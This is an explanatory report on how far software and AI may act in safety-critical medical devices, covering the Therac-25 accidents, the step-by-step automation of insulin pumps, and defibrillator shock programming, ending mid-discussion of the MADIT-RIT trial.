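# What AI may be allowed to do around safety-critical medical devices, and how each widening of its role is decided

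## The roles AI can take, from watching to controlling

A medical device is safety-critical if it can cause serious injury or death by acting wrongly or failing to act. Examples include insulin pumps, ventilators, implanted defibrillators and surgical robots. Software has run inside such machines for decades, and developers now want to add artificial intelligence. The AI could raise an alarm, suggest a dose, change the dose while a nurse watches, or change it with nobody watching. A mistake that is only a nuisance when the AI raises alarms can be fatal when it changes doses unsupervised.

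### The treatment loop

In an ordinary infusion pump, a nurse types in a rate and a motor pushes a drug or other fluid into the patient at that rate. Even these ordinary pumps are dangerous. *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists "key bounce", in which the pump registers one keystroke as several, so that 10 mL an hour becomes 100. In another example, nobody hears the low-battery alarm because the speaker volume is down, and the pump switches off. The FDA's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers* counts over 56,000 reports of pump trouble from 2005 to 2009, about 1% of them deaths and 34% serious injuries. Those figures are old, and a report does not prove that the pump caused the injury, though the FDA attributed many of the events to poor design.

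Now suppose the drug raises blood pressure, and a sensor in an artery measures that pressure. Software could read the sensor and set the pump. This is a closed loop, because each reading changes the treatment, which changes the next reading. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), its guidance for companies that build such devices, treats the loop as a sensor, a control algorithm, an actuator (here the pump) and the patient. The patient is included because the response to the same dose varies between people and from hour to hour in one person, and other drugs interfere with it. The response also lags, so an algorithm that doesn't wait long enough can add a second dose before the first has taken effect.

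Engineers use a few standard terms to discuss device safety. A hazard is something that could injure the patient, such as a sensor that reads low because the patient has moved. Harm is the injury itself, such as a stroke after the software responds to that false reading by giving more of a drug. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, and on which patients, where and by whom it should be used. A controller that is safe with an intensive care nurse nearby may not be safe in an ambulance. An interlock is a separate mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the main software commands, such as a mechanical limit on a pump's speed.

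### Four roles

With the blood pressure pump as the example, the roles differ mainly in where a person stands between the software's error and the patient.

| Role | What the software does | Who can stop an error | Time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Displays the pressure and sounds alarms | The clinician, who makes every change to treatment | As long as the patient can safely go without the right treatment |
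| Decision support | Recommends a new rate | The clinician, before the rate changes | As long as the clinician takes to check |
| Supervised action | Changes the rate while a clinician watches | The clinician, after the change has begun | The gap between the wrong change and the injury |
| Autonomous control | Changes the rate without a person approving each change | The device's own limits, interlocks and fault detection; a person only if an alarm brings one | Possibly none for a person |

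When AI only observes and warns, the risk is that people stop listening. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites studies in which intensive care patients averaged 950 to 987 alarms a day, or about 40 an hour. In one study, only 16.9% of monitoring alarms correctly signalled a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. Even good warnings from AI may make this problem worse by adding to the number of alarms.

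Decision support is in theory the best-protected role, because a person can reject an error before any drug flows. That protection can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. On those twelve, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

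The AI in that experiment was simulated and was wrong three times in ten, a high rate, so the percentages can't be carried over to a hospital ward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the effect's size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Still, a drop that large among trained specialists makes it hard to count a doctor's approval of every dose as a protection until someone has measured how often doctors catch a bad one.

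Supervised action has the same problem, and the supervisor has limited time to step in. The FDA warns in its closed-loop guidance that people may become complacent, watching a device less often and less alertly because they have come to trust it. They may also lose track of the patient's state and lose the skill of setting the dose by hand. So a better controller may leave its supervisor less ready to take over when it fails.

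When a device is under autonomous control, its designer has to assume that no one will step in. If the device detects a fault, it must stop automatic control by itself and enter a fallback mode prepared in advance. An alarm can call a person, but the person arrives late and has to work out what has happened.

Other scales divide these roles differently. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models into four levels, from explaining medical terms up to "agents under supervision". Its example of the top level is a system that drafts an order and queues it for a clinician to sign. Because a person still approves the action before it happens, this system counts as decision support in the table above. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the word "agent" how much a system may do to a patient.

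### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays, and it contained no AI. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed these accidents from lawsuits and government files.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Those were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware protections, relying on software to do the checking. Its safety analysis of March 1983 left out residual software errors, reasoning that testing had already reduced them. However, the analysis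 gave the event "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator made a common slip, typing "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and quickly pressed return through the remaining fields, as she had learned to do. Leveson and Turner explain that one software routine set the beam from the mode entry and could finish reading it before the correction arrived, while another positioned the beam-shaping hardware from the corrected entry. The software apparently had no check that the beam and hardware settings matched.

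The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 the operator had ordered. That looked like an underdose, and the machine often paused for no serious reason, so she pressed the key to proceed. Neither the video nor the audio link to the shielded treatment room was working. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations put the real dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second over an area of about a centimetre. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

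This was nominally supervised action, since a trained person started the beam and had a console in front of her. But she could not have stopped the injury, because it took less than a second and the dose display was wrong after the radiation saturated the detectors.

The Therac-20 had the same software bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived. A physicist, Frank Borger, eventually traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the screen. The bug was harmless on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, but it was lethal on the Therac-25, which lacked them.

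AECL at first repaired faults one at a time. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it changed a switch assembly and told users that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, believed this, so they did not suspect the machine when a patient developed strange burns. A second overdose at Yakima, in January 1987, came from a different software defect. The FDA then decided that software corrections were not enough. Leveson and Turner recount that it required a hardware interlock on the turntable that positions the beam equipment, and that AECL also added a circuit that cuts the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level.

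Leveson and Turner attribute the accidents to several causes, including poor documentation, reused code and the manufacturer's failure to tell hospitals about accidents elsewhere. Their engineering rule is that software should never be solely responsible for safety. The rule applies even more strongly to AI, because an interlock can block a wrong command without anyone having to explain why it was wrong.

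### Conventional and learned controllers

Most devices that control treatment today use conventional control algorithms. The simplest compare a reading with a target and change the dose in proportion to the gap. A more complex method, model-predictive control, uses equations for how the body responds to forecast the effect of several possible dose sequences. It picks the best sequence, delivers the first step and repeats the calculation at the next reading. Both methods are normally deterministic, so the same input gives the same output, and an engineer can write down the calculation, examine it and set limits on the result.

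A learned model gets its calculation from data. Once its developer freezes it, it can give the same output every time for the same input. The main worry is that nobody can tell from its parameters what it will do with an input no one has tried. A model trained on adults in one hospital may be used on a child, or with a new brand of sensor, and still produce a plausible-looking dose. Conventional controllers also fail outside their range, but their designers have a better idea of where that range ends.

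Updates make this worse because retraining can change a model's behaviour in any situation, including those the old version handled safely, so earlier test results may not hold for the new version. The 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice. In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks companies to discuss such designs with the agency.

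A silent trial can partly test an AI without exposing patients to its errors. The AI runs on live patient data, but the people giving care never see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service in which reviewers examined the AI's findings afterwards. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a silent trial should record missing data, delays, changes in the patient population and how often patients fall outside the group the model supports.

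In practice, silent trials are run more loosely than that. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 such trials and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported accuracy statistics, but far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what clinicians on the spot had established about the patient.

In a silent trial of an AI controller, the patient receives the clinician's dose, so the next reading reflects that dose and not the one the AI would have chosen. The trial can therefore show whether the AI's individual choices look sensible, but not what a hundred of them in a row would do. It also cannot measure automation bias, because nobody sees the AI's advice.

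### Where autonomous control is on trial

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) gives the broadest count. It used language models to sort 8,532 AI-related trials on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, up to the end of April 2026. Rokach's Level 1 is silent operation and Level 2 is advice. Level 3 covers software embedded in the clinical workflow, such as automatic triage. At Level 4, the software changes a treatment setting, such as an infusion rate, without a person having to authorise each adjustment.

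Level 4 has 184 trials, about 2% of the total. Insulin delivery accounts for 125 of them in the paper's results and "approximately 130" in its supplement. The supplement also lists roughly ten trials each in anaesthesia and breathing support, eight in nerve and brain stimulation, six in blood pressure control and one in antibiotic infusion. These add up to about 165, leaving about 19 trials unaccounted for. Only six trials received a separate label for "semi-autonomous clinical operation"; Rokach attributes this to inconsistent wording in the source data and considers 184 the more reliable figure. Insulin delivery still makes up most of Level 4 despite these discrepancies, but the smaller counts are rough.

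Level 4 combines supervised action with autonomous control, since a trial qualifies even if an anaesthetist sits beside the patient throughout. It also counts closed loops of every kind, including insulin systems that run on model-predictive control, so the total doesn't show how many learned models are dosing patients.

One trial that does test a learned model, NCT07132151, gives a reinforcement learning system (software that learns from the results of its actions) control of the sedative ciprofol during surgical abortion. The system adjusts the infusion based on vital signs and a measure of sedation depth, and no anaesthetist takes part in individual dosing decisions. In the comparison group, experienced anaesthetists set the dose. Rokach describes the software as continuing to adapt to patient feedback, which would make it harder to test in advance than a model that stays fixed.

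Rokach says insulin leads because glucose gives a controller a well-defined target, engineers have worked on the problem for three decades, and the FDA has an established route to approval. Anaesthetic depth, oxygen saturation and blood pressure also provide continuous signals, but far fewer trials have used them for closed-loop control, so a measurable target is evidently not enough by itself. What justified the role each device's software was given, and what had to be in place first?

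## Insulin pumps: control handed over one step at a time

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin as a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and as larger single doses, called boluses, to cover meals or bring down high glucose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can quickly lead to seizures, coma and death. Too little lets glucose climb and, after some hours, can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

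The difference in speed helps explain why manufacturers let software withhold insulin years before they let it add any. No clinician sits beside someone wearing a pump at home, so supervised action wasn't practical. Pumps went straight from observation to autonomous control, but at first the software could only withhold insulin, and only for a limited time.

| Step | Device and date | New action allowed | Worst new error |
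|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose display | Medtronic Paradigm REAL-Time, 2006 | None; the wearer reads the number and sets the dose | The wearer doses on a wrong number |
| Suspension at low glucose | Medtronic Paradigm Veo, 2009 (outside the US) | Stop insulin for up to two hours | A false low reading stops insulin the wearer needs |
| Predictive suspension | Medtronic MiniMed 640G, 2015 | Stop insulin before glucose is low | A wrong forecast stops insulin when glucose was never going to be low |
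| Automatic basal insulin, with announced meals | Medtronic MiniMed 670G, 2016 | Raise the background flow as well as cut it | A false high reading adds insulin |
| Automatic corrections | Tandem Control-IQ, 2019 | Give a bolus nobody asked for | A false high reading triggers a larger dose at once |
| No meal announcements | CamAPS Liberty, 2026 | Cover a meal nobody has reported | A sensor fault looks like a meal, and the software doses for it |

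### Taking insulin away

The Paradigm Veo sounded an alarm when its sensor read low glucose. If the wearer did not respond, it stopped insulin for up to two hours. The review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* explains that the pump did this because someone with low glucose may be unconscious, and low glucose lasting two to four hours can cause a seizure. The objection was that stopping insulin after a false low reading would raise glucose that had not been low.

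Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested both sides of that argument. They randomly assigned 247 people aged 16 to 70, all with recorded low glucose at night, to three months with a pump that suspended insulin when glucose was low or with a similar pump that only displayed readings. In the suspension group, low-glucose events at night were 31.8% less frequent, and a combined measure of their depth and duration was 37.5% lower. Average glucose over the three months, measured by a glycated haemoglobin blood test, was nearly the same in both groups, and nobody developed ketoacidosis.

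The researchers also looked at 1,438 night-time suspensions that ran the full two hours. Glucose averaged 93 mg/dL when insulin came back on and 169 mg/dL two hours later, when about a quarter of readings were above 200. Suspension therefore had a modest downside, which the two-hour limit kept from growing.

Four people, all in the comparison group, had severe hypoglycaemia (a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help). Four cases are too few to prove that suspending insulin prevents such events, particularly as the trial excluded people who had had more than one in the previous six months. In one of the four, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL, so a pump set to stop at the usual 70 would have kept delivering insulin. Medtronic, which makes the pump, paid for the trial and took part in the analysis.

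Predictive suspension stops insulin earlier, based on a forecast of low glucose. According to the review *Severe Hypoglycemia*, if a wearer's low limit is 60 mg/dL, the MiniMed 640G stops insulin when the reading is within 70 of that limit (130 or lower) and the forecast for half an hour ahead is about 80. Tandem's Basal-IQ stops insulin when its forecast is below 80 mg/dL. A case report, *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes*, says Basal-IQ can suspend insulin for no more than two hours in any two and a half.

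This step remains in use alongside later ones. The FDA's *Product Classification* database still has a separate entry for controllers that may only suspend and resume insulin. In February 2026 the agency cleared new versions of two Medtronic products, predictive suspension and a more powerful controller. According to the clearance file, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, predictive suspension works only in manual mode, where the wearer remains responsible for every dose.

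### Adding insulin

With the MiniMed 670G, software could raise the basal flow as well as lower it, so for the first time a false reading could cause an overdose. The 670G did not give boluses on its own, and the wearer still had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop. The device therefore has two roles, autonomous control of basal insulin and decision support for meal boluses.

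Control-IQ added automatic correction boluses. It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, adjusts basal insulin every five minutes, and gives a bolus when the forecast passes a threshold. Its main evidence came from *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019). At seven US centres, 112 people used the closed loop for six months while 56 used a pump and sensor without automation. Time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference between the groups was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell by about 13 minutes a day.

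Neither group had a severe hypoglycaemic event. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, which the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Control-IQ Technology* attributes to a failed infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body. The full memorandum, available through Innolitics, also lists 12 reports of high glucose with ketosis (a milder build-up of the same acids) in the closed-loop group and 2 in the comparison group. At least part of that gap probably comes from differences in what people reported, because home blood tests found raised ketones 14 times in the closed-loop group and 15 times in the comparison group, which was half the size.

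Brown and colleagues report that in March 2019, during the trial, the researchers switched off automatic control for 33 people because of a software error. The software sometimes stopped insulin wrongly for up to several hours, or gave an unwarranted bolus when it restarted. Nobody was seriously harmed. Participants controlled their pumps manually, for a median of 14 days, until they received a corrected version over the internet. This is fairly strong evidence for having a fallback mode that people already know how to use. It also shows that six months of home use can reveal faults after a manufacturer has finished its own testing.

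Later trials have found much the same benefit. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven randomised trials, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found that time in range rose by 11.75 percentage points, though time below 70 mg/dL during the day did not clearly improve. Outside trials, Boughton, in *Real-world evidence on the CamAPS FX hybrid closed-loop system*, analysed 2024 data from 35,714 users of a competing system and found a median time in range of 69.6%. That is close to the 71% in the 2019 trial, although the analysis excluded anyone who used the closed loop less than 30% of the time.

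The FDA widened the range of people who could use a system separately from the range of actions the system could take. It authorised Control-IQ in 2019 for people aged 14 and over. When it added ages 6 to 13 in June 2020, it required the company to extend a safety study of the product already on sale, according to the clearance record at Innolitics. Another randomised trial followed 102 children aged 2 to 6 for 13 weeks, and the 2025 paper *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* summarises it. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with the closed loop and hardly changed without it. Two children using the closed loop had severe hypoglycaemia, compared with one in the smaller comparison group.

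Pregnancy, which calls for tighter glucose control, came last. Close Concerns' *Tandem's Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system* (2026) describes the supporting trial, published in October 2025 with 88 women. The closed-loop group spent 65% of the time in the narrower pregnancy range of 63 to 140 mg/dL, compared with 50% for the standard-care group. Each group had one severe hypoglycaemic event, and there were two cases of ketoacidosis in the closed-loop group and one in the standard-care group. The FDA cleared the controller for use in pregnancy in April 2026, more than six years after first authorising it.

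### Clearing the sensor, the pump and the algorithm separately

Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) explains that before Control-IQ, the FDA approved automatic insulin controllers only as part of a fixed system in class III, its highest risk class. The evidence therefore applied only to one combination of sensor, pump and software. In December 2019 the agency created a class II category for the software alone, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller". It had already done something similar for sensors, starting with the Dexcom G6, according to T1D Exchange, a diabetes research organisation.

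The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, which defines the controller as a device that calculates drug doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a connected pump to deliver them. A product can stay in class II only if it meets a list of conditions called special controls. These are binding, unlike the agency's general guidance on closed loops.

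Several of the FDA's requirements concern the connections between devices. Unless the FDA accepts an alternative, the controller may take readings only from a sensor cleared for this purpose and send commands only to a pump cleared for it. The controller's manufacturer must specify how accurate the sensor and how reliable the pump must be, and explain how it will ensure that connected products meet those specifications. It must also test what happens when a connection drops, including when a command is in transit or the tubing blocks while the devices are disconnected. The controller must stay safe if it receives data outside the expected range. It must record its commands, the pump's confirmations, faults, alarms and lost connections, so that someone can later work out which component failed. The companies also agree in advance who will investigate complaints, since each of the three manufacturers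 could otherwise blame the others.

The manufacturer must also supply clinical data from the intended users, a study showing that they can operate the device safely, and a training plan. The label must warn against use in children except where evidence supports it, and state how often severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study.

The rule doesn't set passing scores, though, such as a minimum time in range or a maximum rate of severe events. Many of its clauses require whatever is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". An outsider can check that a company ran the required kind of test, but can't tell from the rule alone whether the result was good enough.

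The FDA cleared DBLG2, an Android app from the French company Diabeloop, on 19 December 2025 for people aged 12 and over with type 1 diabetes. According to the app's file, Diabeloop may not distribute it for use with a pump until that pump meets written criteria for software, cybersecurity, communication between devices, usability, labelling and training. If the app loses contact with the sensor or pump, insulin delivery returns to the wearer's preset basal pattern. Another system, Omnipod 5, waits up to 20 minutes for missing readings before it enters a limited mode that gives no more than the preset basal insulin, according to its summary at Innolitics.

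These conditions can delay a product for a long time. The FDA cleared the CamAPS FX algorithm in May 2024, but Close Concerns reported in 2026 that the algorithm still had no compatible pump cleared in the United States. Diabeloop and Sequel Med Tech (2026) expect to launch DBLG2 there with Sequel's pump in 2027.

DBLG2 also has a self-learning module that uses past readings and doses to adjust the wearer's settings for meals, corrections and basal insulin. The learning is limited, since the module tunes a predictive controller rather than replacing it with a model trained from scratch. The FDA cleared the app with a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes Diabeloop can later make without a new application and the tests for those changes. A change that goes beyond the plan and could significantly affect safety needs a new review.

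### How a wrong reading becomes a wrong dose

Fallback modes deal with readings that fail to arrive. A reading that arrives on time, looks plausible and is wrong is harder to catch.

Take an invented adult whose basal insulin exactly matches their needs. One extra unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, spread evenly over five hours. A simplified controller aims for 110 mg/dL and calculates corrections like this:

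correction = (reading − 110) ÷ 50 − insulin on board

Insulin on board is insulin from earlier corrections that has not acted yet. Commercial controllers use more elaborate forecasts, but they also account for past doses.

Suppose true glucose is 130 mg/dL, which calls for 0.4 units, but the sensor reads 230. The formula then gives 2.4 units. By linear arithmetic, that dose would lower glucose to 10 mg/dL. The arithmetic stops being accurate well before glucose falls that low, but the person would also be in serious danger well before then. Without the insulin-on-board term, the controller would order almost the same dose every five minutes, because the reading barely changes in that time, and the total would reach about 13 units in the first half-hour.

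Now limit automatic corrections to 1 unit an hour, and let the sensor go on reading 100 too high.

| Hour | Sensor reading | True glucose | Insulin on board before dose | Dose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 130 | 0 | 1.0 (formula gives 2.4) |
| 1 | 220 | 120 | 0.8 | 1.0 (formula gives 1.4) |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 176 | 76 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 152 | 52 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the sensor recovers before the second dose, the limit prevents a low. The wearer has had only 1 unit, insulin on board prevents any more, and glucose settles at 80. If the fault persists, the total still reaches 2.4 units and the limit only delays the low. Glucose drops below 70 after about three and a quarter hours, instead of two and a half with the single large dose. Low-glucose suspension doesn't help either, because it relies on the same sensor, which shows 152 when the true figure is 52. Someone has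 to notice symptoms or check with a fingerprick. The DBLG2 label accordingly warns that Diabeloop has not tested the system in people with a reduced ability to feel low glucose.

Everyday sensor error is much smaller than this. The sensors in the 2013 suspension trial were off by 13.6% on average. At 130 mg/dL that is about 18 mg/dL, and a reading that much too high would add roughly a third of a unit of insulin, leaving this person at 92 mg/dL instead of 110.

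Suppose the sensor gives a false low, reading 60 when true glucose is 200, and the wearer's basal rate is 1 unit an hour. A two-hour suspension withholds 2 units, which eventually leaves glucose about 100 higher than it would have been, near 300. The wearer also misses the 1.8-unit correction needed at 200. An eight-hour suspension overnight would withhold 8 units and risk ketoacidosis. The time limit on the suspension therefore limits the harm from the error. Insulin-on-board accounting helps with the recovery because, once the readings are right again, the controller has little active insulin to subtract and can correct in full.

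### The Libre 3 sensors

In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they were reading too low. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January 2026. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category on 4 February.

Those figures come from reports to Abbott worldwide, and "associated" does not mean that the sensor caused each injury. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services (2026) passed on an earlier count of 736 severe events, 57 of them in the United States. None of the seven deaths occurred there. About 3 million of the sensors in the US came from a single production line.

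The harm the FDA describes can happen without a closed loop. Someone sees falsely low readings for hours, eats sugar they don't need, and skips or delays insulin. A closed loop would respond to the same readings by cutting insulin itself, and DBLG2 can also ask the wearer to eat carbohydrate. The notice doesn't separate injuries among people who dosed by hand from those among people with connected pumps, so it can't show which group fared worse. But Control-IQ+ and CamAPS FX both accept the Libre 3 Plus, and a product's clearance doesn't rule out later manufacturing faults. Observation is the least powerful role, but if patients dose themselves from the displayed readings, those readings need to be as reliable as the ones that control a pump.

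### Meals nobody announces

Food raises glucose faster than insulin infused under the skin can lower it, so wearers of hybrid systems announce a meal and take a bolus before eating. A controller that has to detect the meal from rising glucose starts late. If it catches up with a large dose, much of that insulin is still working after the meal has been absorbed, and glucose may drop too far. Even announced meals seem to make glucose harder to control. In the Control-IQ trial, time in range was 76% between midnight and 6 a.m. and 70% during the rest of the day.

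The FDA file describes DBLG2 as a hybrid closed loop and requires the wearer to review and confirm each meal bolus that the app recommends, but news reports presented it as the system that had removed meal announcements. PMLiVE's *Diabeloop's DBLG2 receives FDA and CE clearance for automated insulin delivery* described announcing meals as "no longer mandatory". On 3 March 2026 Diabeloop (2026) revised its press release to match the cleared use more closely, and it now tells patients to announce their meals.

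However, people forget to declare meals. Diabeloop found that wearers did not declare about 9% of their meals over 800,000 patient-days of use in Europe. A controller that is safe only when every meal is declared would not be safe in practice, so the evidence for even a hybrid system should cover undeclared meals.

Diabeloop's figures come from DBLG1, the previous version. In a randomised trial with 49 adolescents, time in range was 5.89 percentage points lower, or about 85 minutes a day, when they announced no meals than when they announced all of them. Even without announcements, it was almost 14 points higher than with their usual treatment. Among 1,212 adults in ordinary use, median time in range on days with no announced meals was 3 points below the median for all days. This smaller difference is weaker evidence, because people may skip announcements on days when they eat little. Diabeloop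 reports no overall increase in hypoglycaemia, but says that results varied widely and that some individuals did noticeably worse.

On those numbers, giving up meal announcements loses roughly a quarter to a half of what Control-IQ gained over a pump without automation. That could be a good trade for a teenager who seldom announces meals anyway, but it would probably worsen glucose control for an adult who counts carbohydrates carefully.

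CamAPS Liberty, an optional mode in the CamAPS FX app for people with type 1 diabetes, is the first commercial system approved for use without the user entering meals. CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced on 8 January that the company's notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices for the European market, had approved the mode, giving it the CE mark required for sale there. CamDiab planned a pilot before a wider launch.

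Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* describes the new mode as a more proactive version of the existing algorithm, one that anticipates glucose changes and adjusts insulin within set safety limits. The wearer does not count carbohydrates or take a bolus before eating. Rayhan Lal's *Fully closed-loop systems* reviews home-built systems that people already run this way, and finds that they still need expert set-up and have difficulty when the body's response to insulin changes quickly, as it does during exercise.

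CamDiab's announcement quotes a study participant who felt "on a holiday" while using a fully closed loop, but it gives no figures for time in range or the rate of severe events. When the feature was introduced in March, Close Concerns asked how its results compared with the standard app's, whether anything would return users to manual mode, and what the fallbacks were if something failed. In a release from CamDiab's partner mylife Diabetes Care about a later launch, Roman Hovorka, who runs CamDiab, spoke of beginning to build "the real-world evidence".

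## Implanted defibrillators and brain stimulators: acting alone within limits a clinician sets

An implanted defibrillator has to act alone because a person whose heart stops pumping is unconscious within seconds, whereas someone wearing an insulin pump can often feel that something is wrong and take over. The device, formally an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), sits under the skin of the chest and usually has a wire running through a vein into the heart. Doctors offer it to people who have survived a dangerous heart rhythm or are at high risk of one.

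There are two such rhythms. In ventricular tachycardia, faulty electrical activity makes the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, beat very fast. The person may faint or feel little, and sometimes the rhythm stops by itself. In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood, and without a shock the person usually dies within minutes.

### From heartbeat to shock

The device measures heart rate by timing the gap between beats, and a gap of 300 milliseconds means 200 beats a minute. A clinician divides the possible rates into zones and chooses what the device does in each. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* gives the settings that one centre used for people with heart failure who had never had a dangerous rhythm.

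| Heart rate (beats a minute) | What the device has to detect | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 170 to 200 | A rate in this range | Records the episode and gives no treatment |
| Above 200 | 30 of the last 40 gaps shorter than 300 ms, which takes about 9 seconds | Tries bursts of pacing first |
| Above 250 | Gaps shorter than 240 ms over the last 8 beats | Treats the rhythm as fibrillation, after a shorter wait |

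Manufacturers count beats differently. *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* explains that the company's devices compare the ten most recent gaps between beats with the threshold for each zone. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2019) recommends settings for five manufacturers' devices. In one of its options for Boston Scientific, eight of the ten gaps must be short, and the fast rhythm must then last another 5 seconds at 250 beats a minute, or 12 seconds at 185.

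A fast heart rate doesn't always need a shock. Exercise and atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, can both speed up the ventricles. The device distinguishes these from ventricular tachycardia by comparing the electrical shape of each beat with a stored template of the patient's normal beat. Some devices also check whether the rate jumped suddenly, since exercise raises it gradually, and whether the gaps between beats are regular. Stiles and colleagues apply these checks only up to 230 beats a minute for several manufacturers' devices. Above that rate, the device treats the rhythm whatever the shape of the beats, because failing to shock someone in ventricular fibrillation is worse than giving an unnecessary shock.

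Treatment usually starts with the gentlest option, antitachycardia pacing. The device sends a burst of about eight small pulses slightly faster than the heart is beating, which can break the electrical circuit that keeps the tachycardia going. If the heart is beating at 188 beats a minute, for example, pulses spaced at 88% of the gap between beats come at about 213 a minute. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial with 634 patients in which pacing ended roughly 70% of fast ventricular tachycardias without a shock. If pacing fails, the device charges its capacitors and delivers a shock. Trying pacing first can delay a shock the patient needs, and it occasionally speeds up the rhythm.

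All of these steps are deterministic rules. A cardiologist can read the stored recording afterwards and work out which rule led to the shock.

Expert recommendations from 2015, summarised by Healio (2016), say that a defibrillator implanted as a precaution should wait for 6 to 12 seconds of fast rhythm, or 30 beats, before treating it. To approve the shock, a qualified clinician would have to be awake, receive a recording, read it and reply in about the same time. The patient can't approve it either. Waiting even two or three minutes for an answer would lose much of the benefit of implanting the device.

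### The trials that made defibrillators wait

For years clinicians programmed defibrillators to act fast. The drawback was inappropriate therapy, meaning pacing or shocks for a rhythm that didn't need them. The shocks are painful and can leave people afraid of the next one.

The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) describes the MADIT-RIT trial, which tested whether the devices should be slower to treat fast heart rates. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three kinds of programming. With conventional settings, the device treated rates of 170 to 199 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds and rates of 200 or more after 1 second. With high-rate settings, it treated only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds. With delayed settings, it waited 60 seconds before treating rates of 170 to 199.

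AbuBaha and colleagues report that 20% of patients received inappropriate therapy with conventional settings, compared with about 4% with either high-rate or delayed settings. The risk of death with high-rate settings was less than half that with conventional settings. With delayed settings it was 44% lower, but the confidence interval in BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) just includes no effect. Fainting was no more common with either alternative.

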